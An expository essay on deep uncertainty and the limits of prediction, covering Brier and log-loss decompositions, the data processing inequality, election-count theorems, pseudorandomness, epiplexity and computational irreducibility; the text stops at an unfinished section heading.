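# Deep uncertainty as a limit on prediction, and why more computing power cannot remove it

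## What a prediction needs, and three ways of not knowing

People face deep uncertainty when they have to make a decision but do not know, or cannot agree on, how the relevant part of the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or which outcomes matter. Deep uncertainty limits what anyone can predict, and it is easy to confuse with a more ordinary limit, which is that the forecaster has not worked out what the known facts imply. More calculation helps with the ordinary limit, but it cannot supply missing facts that decide the outcome, however fast the computer.

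The best-known example of a predictor with neither problem comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902), he imagined an intellect that knows, at a single instant, every force at work in nature and the position of everything in it, and that is also "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis". Nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect, he wrote, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers call it Laplace's demon.

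So the demon needs complete data and the power to analyse them, and computing power supplies only the second. Laplace's own examples show that a forecaster can have one without the other. Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and expected it back in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how much the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would change the timing of its return. After what Laplace calls "immense calculations", he predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April. Clairaut already had the recorded sightings and needed only to do the arithmetic, which a modern computer could have done for him.

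A molecule of air is a different case. Laplace thought its path just as certain as a planet's, the only difference being our ignorance. But nobody has the molecule's starting position, or those of the molecules it will hit, and a faster computer does not bring them any closer. (Quantum mechanics has since cast doubt on whether even complete data would fix the future. That is one more reason why the data side of the demon's equipment is the hard side.)

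### What a predictor has to go on

Real predictors work from partial data. A predictor's *information set* is all the information it has when it makes its prediction, including what it has learned from past data.

Laplace gives an example with three urns, A, B and C. One holds only black balls and the other two hold only white ones, and somebody is about to draw a ball from C. A person who knows no more than this should put the chance of black at one third. A person who also knows that A holds white balls should say one half, and a person who knows that both A and B hold white balls can be certain of black. The urns are the same in all three cases, and the probabilities differ because each person has different information.

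A *possible world* is one complete assignment of values to all the inputs, known and unknown, that fits what the predictor knows. In the example, the first person has three possible worlds to consider, with the black balls in A, in B or in C. Learning about A rules out one of them, and then learning about B leaves only one. When the worlds are equally likely, the probability of an event is the share of worlds in which it happens.

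Calling an outcome "unpredictable" is therefore incomplete without saying for whom. Yan and Rahal (2025) make this criticism of research on how people's lives turn out in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, where they write that claims about predictability are "entirely conditional on information sets". An outcome that nobody can predict from a survey might be easy to predict from data nobody has collected yet.

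### Scoring a forecast

Comparing predictors takes a score. The most common one for yes-or-no questions goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Glenn Brier, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its modern form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between that number and the stated probability, averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event fails to happen, the same forecast scores 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Brier's original formula added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his published figures are twice the modern ones.)

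*Log loss* is the main alternative. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, again averaged over questions, and lower is better. Using natural logarithms, the 70% forecast scores about 0.36 if the event happens and about 1.20 if it does not. Log loss penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite log loss, which keeps their average infinite however good their later forecasts are.

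Under both scores, people do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they say so. Rounding up to 100% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself", and he saw this incentive to be honest as the main attraction of his method.

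*Calibration* is a separate property, and a weaker one than it sounds. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Brier's paper includes a set of ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. A forecaster who had said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated on this set and would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.095, because they distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones.

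### A multiplication, a card and a box

With these terms in hand, it is possible to separate three conditions that everyday speech lumps together as "not knowing".

*Logical uncertainty* is not knowing what follows from facts one already has, because one hasn't worked it out. For example, most people can quickly see that the last digit of 7,919 × 6,841 is 9, but it takes work to find out whether the thousands digit is odd or even. Before doing that work, a reasonable person would give each answer a 50% chance, even though the two numbers are consistent with only one possible world. A minute with a pencil gives 54,173,879, so the digit is odd, and the expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to zero without any new facts. Laplace thought that different data were one of the main causes of differing opinions, but he noticed that people also disagree for this second reason, since two people with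 the same data can reach different results, "especially in very complicated questions".

Suppose someone shuffles a deck of 52 cards and lays one face down. The chance that it is a heart is 25%, because 13 of the 52 equally likely cards are hearts. This is *risk*: inputs are missing, but the possible outcomes and their odds are known. A 25% forecast has an expected Brier score of about 0.19, and no method using the same information can have a better expected score. A supercomputer could run through the 52 cases a trillion times and would still get 25%, but seeing that the card is red would raise the chance to 50%.

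The third case, deep uncertainty, is like a sealed box that arrives in the post from an unknown sender. Its possible contents can't be counted like the cards in a deck. One person might list a book, a gift and a misdirected order, while another might worry about something dangerous, and the true contents may be on neither list. Either person can name a probability if pressed, but they have no agreed way to settle whose is better before the box is opened. Deep uncertainty also includes what theorists call *unawareness*, where some possibilities have no stated probability because nobody has thought of them. The distinction between deep uncertainty and risk has a long history in economics and is usually traced to Frank Knight.

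A comparison of two coins in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) suggests that the box differs from the card even if a person can put a number on both. One coin is known to be fair. The observer knows nothing about the other coin's bias, so every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" seems equally likely. The standard calculation gives a probability of one half for heads in both cases, so the difference between them is lost in that number. The person facing the box knows even less, because they don't have a list of possible outcomes like "heads, tails" to start from.

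### Chance and lack of knowledge

Most of the technical literature sorts uncertainty into two kinds instead. *Aleatoric* uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) is supposed to come from chance and to be irreducible. *Epistemic* uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) is supposed to come from ignorance and to shrink as information arrives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person may be equally unsure about both, but can look up the second in a dictionary.

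The face-down card fits neither description. Its face is already fixed, so nothing random is left to happen, and turning it over would settle the question just as the dictionary settles the Swahili word. But it also looks like chance, because a player who may not touch the card is as stuck as someone waiting for a coin to land, and no calculation will reveal it. Calling the uncertainty chance or ignorance does not show what would help the player.

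A coin in the air is not clearly a better example of pure randomness than the card. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that no further information could reduce the uncertainty about a coin flip "except Laplace's demon", so they concede that a being with complete knowledge of the physics could predict the result. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, likewise observe that a roll of a fair die, the standard example of pure randomness, is also a purely physical process. Engineers have tended not to worry about this. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, let the label depend on the modeller, who calls uncertainty epistemic if they see a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not.

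Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a short proof of the difficulty, using an example in which a hidden switch is on or off with equal probability. At one site, every reading is a coin flip unrelated to the switch; at a second site, every reading shows the switch's position. All the past data come from the first site, and the prediction concerns the second. A million more readings from the first site leave the forecast at 50%, while one reading from the second makes it certain. The field's usual mathematical measure classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic, but the field usually defines epistemic uncertainty as the part that vanishes with more training data, so the measure and the definition cannot both be right. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which observations one is able to make. The example is artificial, but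 the card on the table has much the same structure, because a player learns nothing about it from a thousand hands dealt from other decks and can identify it with one peek.

The other two cases also fit this classification poorly. The unfinished multiplication is a lack of knowledge, so it should count as epistemic, but more data would not help because no data are missing. The sealed box is also epistemic, which puts it in the same class as the Swahili word, even though the word has two candidate answers and the right one can be looked up in a book.

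Researchers do not agree on what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" measure. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, describe a learner that has narrowed its options to two models. In a coin version of their example, one model predicts that the coin always lands heads and the other that it always lands tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the remaining models, the learner has as much of it as possible. If it means the number of models remaining, the learner has almost none. Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an experiment on twelve methods that output separate aleatoric and epistemic figures; for every method, the two figures rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 (1 would mean that they ranked every case identically).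 Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), blame the scheme for having room for only two concepts when researchers have been using it for several more.

The multiplication, the card and the box are a better guide to what computers can do about prediction, though most real questions contain some of each. Consider a poker player who holds two hearts and sees two more among the three cards face up on the table. Two cards are still to come, and one more heart completes a flush. A player who hasn't calculated the odds might call it fifty-fifty and expect a Brier score of 0.25. Calculating them from the 47 unseen cards, 9 of which are hearts, gives a chance of about 35% and an expected score of about 0.227. More arithmetic cannot improve the forecast, because the next two cards are face down in the deck. If the deck belongs to a stranger, the player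 also has to wonder whether the deal is honest, and nobody at the table can supply odds for that.

Calculation was worth a little over 0.02 in this hand and the full 0.25 in the multiplication. For the single face-down card, it is worth nothing once the player has counted the hearts. Which kinds of ignorance does more computation reduce, and by how much?

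## Why the information available fixes the best possible score

A forecaster's average penalty has two parts, and more computation can reduce only one of them. The other depends only on the information available, so it is the same whether the forecaster uses a pencil or a supercomputer. For the Brier score, school algebra is enough to prove this.

Suppose that an event has probability p given everything in a forecaster's information set. This *true conditional probability* is the share of the possible worlds, weighted by how likely each one is, in which the event happens. The forecaster states a probability q, which may or may not equal p. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)². Otherwise the penalty is q². The expected Brier score is therefore

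p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

To check the equals sign, multiply out both sides. Each comes to p − 2pq + q².

The forecaster controls only q, which appears on the right side of the equation only in (p − q)². A square is never negative, so no method has an expected score below p(1 − p), and only a forecast of q = p achieves it. If the true conditional probability is 0.7, the lowest possible expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who says either 90% or 50% has an expected score of 0.25, because both forecasts are 0.2 away from the true probability.

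The quantity p(1 − p) is the *irreducible error*, and (p − q)² is the *approximation error*. The poker player who gave the flush a 50% chance had an expected score of 0.25, of which about 0.227 was irreducible. In the unfinished multiplication, p was 1, so all of the 0.25 was approximation error.

A track record covers many questions, and p changes with the evidence on each. Averaging both sides of the equation deals with this. The average score equals the average of p(1 − p) plus the average of (p − q)², and again only the approximation error depends on the method. The best average score that any method can reach from a given information set is the *accuracy ceiling*. (Since low Brier scores are good ones, a ceiling on accuracy is a floor under the score.)

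### The same split for log loss

Log loss splits in the same way, but the two parts have different formulas. A forecaster who states the true probability p has an expected log loss of

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is the *entropy* of the event. It is zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to happen, and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.7 it is 0.611. The average of H(p) over all the evidence a forecaster might have is the *conditional entropy* of the outcome given the information set.

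A forecaster who states q instead expects −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Subtracting H(p) leaves the extra penalty for stating the wrong odds:

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Information theorists call this the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the stated odds from the true ones. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Inverting the fractions gives −D = p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Applying the inequality to each logarithm shows that −D is at most (q − p) + (p − q), which is zero.

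Averaging over the evidence shows that, in general, expected log loss equals the conditional entropy plus the average divergence between the true conditional odds and the stated ones. The same steps work for any number of outcomes. When p is 0.7, the forecaster who says 50% has an expected log loss of 0.693 and the one who says 90% has 0.765, even though their expected Brier scores are equal. The lowest expected log loss either could achieve is 0.611.

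A forecaster who ignored the available information and always quoted the event's overall frequency would expect a log loss equal to the event's ordinary entropy. One who used the information perfectly would expect a log loss equal to the conditional entropy. The difference is the *mutual information* between the evidence and the outcome, which is the largest expected improvement the information allows. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) builds on this identity but credits it to T. DelSole's work on climate. An early version of that work, *Predictability and Information Part I* (2003), starts from a very weak definition, under which an event is predictable if observations change its probabilities at all, whereas mutual information measures the size of the change.

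A similar split exists for every score that, like these two, gives forecasters their best expected result only when they report what they actually believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such scores *strictly proper*. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended an older breakdown of the Brier score to all such scores, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove a version for any stated level of information. The Brier algebra shows that the split is exact for that score too, so Catt's passing remark that it is exact only for log loss is too strong. However, the best improvement equals the mutual information only for log loss.

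### Processing what one already has

According to the *data processing inequality*, nothing a program computes from a body of data carries more information about an outcome than the data itself. A forecaster therefore cannot get below the floor by processing the same data further, for example by running simulations or reasoning about the evidence for longer.

Suppose one forecaster has the raw data and a rival has only the output of a program that ran on them. The first forecaster can run the same program and copy the rival's prediction, so the best average score from the data is at least as good as the best from the output, however elaborate the program is. Having the output as well as the data doesn't help, because the data already determine the output and the true conditional probability is unchanged. Random numbers don't help either if they have no connection with the outcome. Each forecast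 they could produce has an expected score no better than the best the data allow, so the average of those scores can't be better.

Processing can, however, discard information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an abstract example that can be restated in terms of rain. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of day, one with a 90% chance of rain and one with a 10% chance. For a forecaster who can tell them apart, the best possible expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A program that discards the kind of day and always says 50% scores 0.25, yet it is perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check would not detect the problem. Losing the information raises the Brier score by exactly 0.16, or the log loss by 0.368, and no later adjustment of the program's output can reverse that increase.

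For someone who never had a way to tell the days apart, though, the full 0.25 is irreducible. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) notes that many authors call the floor "aleatoric" and the excess above it "epistemic". But in this example, having a single instrument moves 0.16 from the floor to the excess.

Catt states the consequence for computing in a corollary he calls "complexity futility". The largest possible gain over quoting the base rate is the mutual information, "regardless of the complexity of the forecasting method or the computational resources deployed". He is an independent researcher and says that the underlying results are standard and that his contribution is to assemble them for forecasters. The corollary follows from the short proof above, so it doesn't depend on his authority.

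His examples show how quickly the available gain can run out. In a series where each value is 0.3 times the previous one plus random noise, the most that any method can gain in log loss is 0.047 one step ahead and about 0.004 two steps ahead. The decline need not be steady. For a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern, knowing only the current value is worth 0.14 one month ahead, almost nothing at six months and about 0.5 at twelve, when the same season comes round again. (Some of the printed figures need checking. For a series with a multiplier of 0.95, Catt puts the gain above 0.5 as far as ten steps ahead, but his own formula gives 0.22 at ten steps.)

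A small gain in log loss also means a small gain on other measures. On yes-or-no questions, Pinsker's inequality implies that the best possible improvement in Brier score is at most half the best possible improvement in log loss. In the rain example, the best possible improvements are 0.16 in Brier score and 0.368 in log loss, so the bound of 0.184 is fairly tight. Fano's inequality gives a similar limit for guesses among many options. With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, identifying the right one takes ten yes-or-no answers. If the evidence supplies only as much information as two such answers, no method can pick the right outcome more than 30% of the time.

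The error in numerical predictions also has a minimum. Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Prediction, Generalization, and Recursion*, derive a lower bound on the typical size of the error from the conditional entropy, and the bound applies to any algorithm, deterministic or randomized. If tomorrow's temperature, given everything known today, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, no algorithm can have a root-mean-square error below 3 degrees. Fang and Zhu count all past training data as part of what the predictor knows, so learning from those data can't bring the error below the bound.

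### Counting the worlds by hand

The most thorough use of computing power in prediction would be to go through every possible world, and in a small enough election a person can do this by hand. Ada, Ben and Cleo vote yes or no, each as if by flipping a fair coin, and the majority wins. Ada has voted yes. Four worlds remain:

- Ben and Cleo both vote yes, and yes wins.
- Ben votes yes and Cleo votes no, and yes wins.
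- Ben votes no and Cleo votes yes, and yes wins.
- Ben and Cleo both vote no, and no wins.

The best guess is "yes", which is right in three worlds out of four. The enumeration is complete, so more computation cannot improve the guess, and someone would have to ask Ben or Cleo to do better.

Suppose Ben answers. Half the time he agrees with Ada and the result is settled, and half the time he disagrees and Cleo's answer decides it. The best guess is now certain to be right in half the cases and has a 50% chance of being right in the others, which averages 75%, the same as before he answered. Yet the best average Brier score has improved from 0.1875 to 0.125. Percent correct does not reflect this improvement because it depends only on which side a forecaster favours, so 51% and 99% count as the same answer. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) notes that this measure,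 arguably the most common one in machine learning, is proper but not strictly proper, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score, but so does stating many other probabilities.

### A large electorate

With many voters, listing the worlds becomes impractical, but a simple formula gives the best possible accuracy. Suppose we know a share s of the votes, selected at random. Each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1. If K is the sum of the known votes and U the sum of the unknown ones, yes wins when K + U is positive. Since U is as likely to be positive as negative, the best guess is whichever side leads among the known votes.

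In a large electorate of n voters, by the central limit theorem, K and U are approximately independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations √(sn) and √((1 − s)n). If we divide each sum by its standard deviation and plot the pair as a point, with the known votes on the horizontal axis and the unknown votes on the vertical axis, every direction from the origin is equally likely.

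The known votes favour yes when the point lies to the right of the vertical axis. Yes actually wins when √s times the horizontal coordinate plus √(1 − s) times the vertical one is positive. That condition marks out one side of a line through the origin, and the line makes an angle with the vertical axis whose cosine is √s. The best guess fails only when the point falls in one of the two wedges between the line and the axis. Together the wedges take up arccos(√s)/π of all directions, so

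accuracy = 1 − arccos(√s)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

This result is from *Gaussian bounds for noise correlation of functions* (Mossel, 2009). The best possible guess is right about 60% of the time with 10% of the votes revealed, 75% with half revealed, and about 90% with 90% revealed. Even with 99% revealed, it is wrong in about 3% of elections. In an electorate of a million fair-coin voters, the final margin is typically about a thousand votes. The last 10,000 votes typically shift the margin by about a hundred, which is enough to overturn a narrow lead.

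Pollsters do much better than this with tiny samples, because real votes are not independent flips of a fair coin. Suppose instead that every voter in the million has a 52% chance of backing the same candidate, but nobody knows which one. A random sample of 10,000 votes (1% of the total) then picks the wrong winner only about once in 30,000 tries. The same sample is 53% accurate under the fair-coin assumption. The sampled votes help the pollster mainly because they carry information about the rest.

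### How the outcome depends on the missing inputs

The share of inputs that are missing does not by itself determine the cap, as a change of voting rule shows. Suppose the votes are still fair coin flips, but the motion passes only if the total number of yes votes is odd, a rule that mathematicians call *parity*. If 999,999 of a million votes are known, the last one still decides the outcome, and the best guess is right 50% of the time. If instead the chair's vote alone decides the motion, knowing only that vote makes the best guess right 100% of the time, though the other 999,999 are missing.

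The next table gives the accuracy of the best guess under each rule when the revealed votes are a random sample. Under the chair's rule, the sample may or may not include the chair.

| Share of votes revealed | Majority decides | Chair decides | Odd total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 97% | 99.5% | 50% |

With a small sample of votes, the majority's decision is easier to predict than the chair's, because each sampled vote provides a little evidence about the majority, while the chair is probably not in the sample. The chair's decision becomes easier to predict than the majority's when the sample is large.

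The *influence* of an input is the probability that flipping it alone would flip the outcome. When the chair alone decides, the chair has an influence of 1 and everyone else has none. Under majority rule with a million fair-coin voters, each voter's influence is less than one in a thousand. Mossel proved that if yes and no are equally likely at the outset and no single input has much influence, the accuracy of the best guess cannot exceed the majority curve, 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π, by more than a small amount, which shrinks to zero as the largest influence does.

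An earlier theorem concerns how settled such an outcome can look partway through the count. Gil Kalai and Ehud Friedgut conjectured it while studying social choice, under the name "It Ain't Over Till It's Over", and Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved it. Write f for the rule, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, and suppose that the votes are independent fair coins. Someone reveals each vote independently with probability s, where s is less than 1. For every s and every small ε > 0, there are numbers δ > 0 and τ > 0 such that, if the average of f is zero and no input has an influence above τ,

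P( |E[f | revealed votes]| > 1 − δ ) ≤ ε

The expression E[f | revealed votes] is the probability of yes minus the probability of no, given the votes revealed so far. It is close to 1 or −1 when the result is nearly settled. In words, after a random part of the count, the election is very likely still at least slightly open, by a margin δ that does not depend on the number of voters.

Both conditions are needed for the theorem. The outcome has to be balanced, or at least not too lopsided, because a motion that passes in all but one in a million worlds is nearly settled before anybody votes. Influence has to be low because a balanced rule can still be settled by a single vote, as the chair's rule is once the chair's vote appears. An outcome can also stay open without low influence. Under parity every input has an influence of 1, so the theorem does not apply, yet parity is the hardest of the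 three rules to predict.

A "slightly open" outcome can be very close to certain. Mossel and colleagues show that δ can shrink roughly like ε raised to the power s/(1 − s), with majority as the extreme case. At s = 0.9 the power is 9. For a large majority vote, a direct calculation shows that after 90% of the count, in one election out of ten, the trailing side has less than about one chance in 2.5 million of winning. That chance is too small to limit prediction in practice. The theorem rules out certainty but still allows great confidence, while the arcsine formula gives the average accuracy a forecaster can expect.

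Eldan, Wigderson and Wu (2022), in *An Optimal "It Ain't Over Till It's Over" Theorem*, proved a nearly optimal bound on how few votes can remain hidden while the result stays open. The hidden share needs to be only slightly larger than one divided by the logarithm of 1/τ, where τ is the largest influence of any voter. Cutting the largest influence from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only roughly halves the share that must stay hidden. To show that the share cannot be much smaller, they use a rule that divides the voters into small groups and passes a motion only if every group contains at least one yes. Under this rule, if the hidden share is much smaller than the bound, there is a substantial chance that the votes already revealed settle the result.

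### What the proof assumes

The floor under the score applies only to a fixed set of information. It can fall when a program collects new inputs, for example by reading a thermometer or telephoning a voter. Larger forecasting systems have often learned from more data as well as used more computation. Training data are part of the information set, so a larger system's better score doesn't by itself show that the extra computation was responsible. New inputs also don't necessarily lower the floor steadily. Under parity with two votes missing, learning one of them doesn't lower the floor at all, and then learning the other lowers it by the full 0.25.

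The proof also concerns average scores, so a forecaster can beat the ceiling for a while by luck. Suppose a set of independent events each have a true probability of 70%, and a bold forecaster says 100% every time while an honest one says 70%. Over ten questions, the bold forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever at most one event fails to occur, which happens about 15% of the time. Over a hundred questions, the bold forecaster wins less than once in a thousand tries. A short winning streak is therefore poor evidence that someone has found a way to beat the ceiling on average.

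The algebra above also requires that the predictor not influence the outcome. If publishing a forecast changes who votes, p depends on q, and the algebra no longer applies as it stands.

The bound also depends on p existing. The forecaster doesn't have to know p, though Catt points out that real methods generally can't reach the bound because nobody knows the true conditional odds. But the evidence and the outcome must have a definite joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of the two. The description of the problem supplies one for cards and coin-flipping voters, but nobody can write one down for the sealed box from an unknown sender, so "the best possible average score" has no agreed value there.

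The proof compares every method with an ideal one that states p exactly, and it puts no limit on the computation needed to find p. With a hundred unknown votes, there are about 10³⁰ possible worlds. A standard formula quickly counts the winning ones under majority rule, but there may be no shortcut for a more complicated rule. A forecaster with all the relevant information can then still fall far short of the best possible score because it lacks computing power.

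## What more computation does remove

In chess, both players know the rules and can see every piece. These facts determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows the answer. In principle, a very short program could find it by following every move and reply to the end of the game and then working backwards from the results. But the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games. Someone who puts the chance of a forced win at 5% is expressing logical uncertainty, and their entire expected loss is approximation error, which computation can remove. Some things that look like pure chance turn out to be the same kind of problem.

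### Output that only looks random

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random string of bits, the *seed*, into a much longer string. The seed determines the output, so anyone who has it can reproduce the whole string. Cryptographers also require that no feasible program without the seed can distinguish the output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A program is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. So no feasible program, given only the output so far, can guess the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time.

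Suppose the generator is public, the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million bits. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the generator on all 2¹²⁸ possible seeds and eliminate those whose output did not match the bits seen so far. After 160 bits, the chance that any wrong seed remained would be about one in four billion, so the observer could predict the rest of the string almost perfectly. A computer that checked a billion billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to check them all.

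A real forecaster therefore stays at 50% on every bit, with a Brier score of 0.25. The gap is just as large in log loss, measured in base 2 so that a fair coin flip adds one bit of loss. The unlimited observer has an expected loss of about 128 bits over the whole string. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove that a feasible program must lose almost the full million bits.

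Both observers have seen the same bits, so the accuracy ceiling is the same for both. After the first 160 bits or so, the irreducible error is practically zero, and the real forecaster's whole loss is approximation error that no feasible amount of computing will remove. (Nobody has proved that such generators exist. They require functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and a proof that there are any would also settle the famous P versus NP problem. Modern cryptography relies on them all the same.)

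### What a limited observer can gain

A forecaster can gain from more computation on data they already have. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because its proof assumes that a forecaster with the raw data can run any program a rival has run, however long it takes. For example, someone who has a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes already has, as the inequality counts information, all the information about those primes. Telling them the primes would add no information, but it could save them more computation than anyone can carry out.

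Finzi and colleagues propose two measures that take the observer's budget into account. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to some data X and runs within a time limit T. Add the length of the program, |P|, to the expected number of bits needed to record the data using its probabilities:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Let P\* be the program with the smallest total. Its length is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with that budget can extract. The second term, E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)], is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to this observer. A million coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that assigns 50% to each outcome does as well as any other. The pseudorandom string has nearly the same values for an observer with a feasible budget, but an observer with unlimited computation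 would find only about 128 bits of randomness in it.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is their example of structure that comes from computation. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. The rules and the learning algorithm fit into a short program, so by the measures of classical information theory, the finished system contains almost no information that was not already in that program. Yet its network holds megabytes of learned numbers, which the algorithm produced only after running for thousands of hours on specialised chips. Those numbers are valuable because nobody can search every possible game, which would make them unnecessary.

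### Three rules and some hidden cells

Finzi and colleagues also tested how well neural networks learn to predict *cellular automata*. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule set each cell's new state from its old state and those of its two neighbours. The networks were transformers, the type used in today's language models, and had to predict the row 48 steps after a given starting row. The starting row and the rule completely determine the answer, so the networks had all the information they needed once the training examples were enough to identify the rule.

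The results depended heavily on the rule. Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so 48 steps only shift the row sideways, and the networks learned this quickly. Under rule 54, which produces complex but partly regular patterns, they improved slowly and kept improving with more computing. Under rule 30, they made no progress.

Finzi and colleagues call the rule 30 outputs "inherently intractable to predict with limited computation", which is too strong for this experiment. Running 64 cells for 48 steps takes 3,072 updates, which an ordinary computer finishes in a tiny fraction of a second. The networks had to give the final row without writing down the rows in between, so their failure is evidence only about that way of computing.

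In another experiment, the same team separated the loss caused by too little computation from the loss caused by missing information. They used rule 30 again, but with 32 cells and only 4 steps, and hid up to five cells of the starting row from the network. With h cells hidden, 2ʰ starting rows fit the visible cells. With training, the network's log loss fell to h bits, the information in the hidden cells, and then stopped. The computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network were checking every candidate row against the output cells already revealed.

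The hidden cells also show the limits of epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues write that computation can create information, and in their sense it can, because a limited observer can use the result but not the raw material. They make the same case for synthetic data, the machine-made text on which developers train language models. But the data processing inequality still holds for mutual information, so no computation can supply a fact that is independent of its inputs. A program that plays chess against itself can discover what the rules imply, but it cannot discover who will be world champion in ten years, because the same rules are compatible with many different champions.

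### Limits of effort

Even when every input is known, there may be no quick way to compute the answer. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to learn its state after n steps is to go through all n steps, and he conjectured that most processes are like this. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out that this wording is too strict, because a program could go through slightly different states and correct the difference at the end without saving any real work. They offer a definition that allows for such programs, and prove that if a process is irreducible in their sense, no computation can find its nth state faster than a step-by-step simulation can.

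The starting row of an automaton is known exactly, so only the computation remains to be done, whereas forecasting a chaotic system would require knowing its starting state with unlimited precision. It is hard to be sure that no shortcut exists. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, note that nobody knows a shortcut for computing every cell of rule 30, but they read Wolfram's principle as a claim about what people know, not necessarily about the process itself. They also cite work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who replaced groups of cells with single cells and found that some irreducible automata have predictable large-scale features. A forecaster who needs only the broad outline may be able to skip most of the steps.

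A second limit comes from reasoning with probabilities. The philosopher David Kinney uses it to argue against longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a leading priority today. He represents a theory of the world as a *belief network*, a set of propositions in which the probability of each depends on certain others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a proposition in such a network has any chance of being true. Unless P equals NP, which most experts doubt, no algorithm can decide this for every network in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of propositions. Kinney concludes that we may be unable to tell which distant catastrophes are possible, and that advice to prevent them would then give us little guidance.

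A forecaster who doesn't need an exact probability can estimate it by random sampling. This is efficient before any evidence comes in, but Kinney points out that no similarly efficient method works for every network once the forecaster has to take observations into account. Halving the error also takes four times as many samples. In his example, if an estimate accurate to within five percentage points takes a minute, one accurate to within a hundredth of a point takes about 174 days.

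Kinney, however, concludes more from Cooper's theorem than it supports. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for all networks, but fast methods could still exist for most of the networks people care about. Kinney accepts that sparsely connected networks can be easy, but replies that we have no reason to expect catastrophes to be among the easy cases. That is fair, but we still don't know how hard it is to compute the probability of any particular catastrophe. The theorem also assumes that the network and all its probabilities are given. Nobody has those probabilities for the distant future, and a proof that P equals NP would not provide them.

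Irreducibility and NP-hardness limit prediction through the amount of computation required, so more computing power can in principle ease both limits. A machine that runs faster than an irreducible process can simulate it ahead of time. The gains can be small, though. If a program checks every combination of true and false values for a set of propositions, doubling the computer's speed lets it handle only one more proposition in the same time.

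### An apple on a webcam

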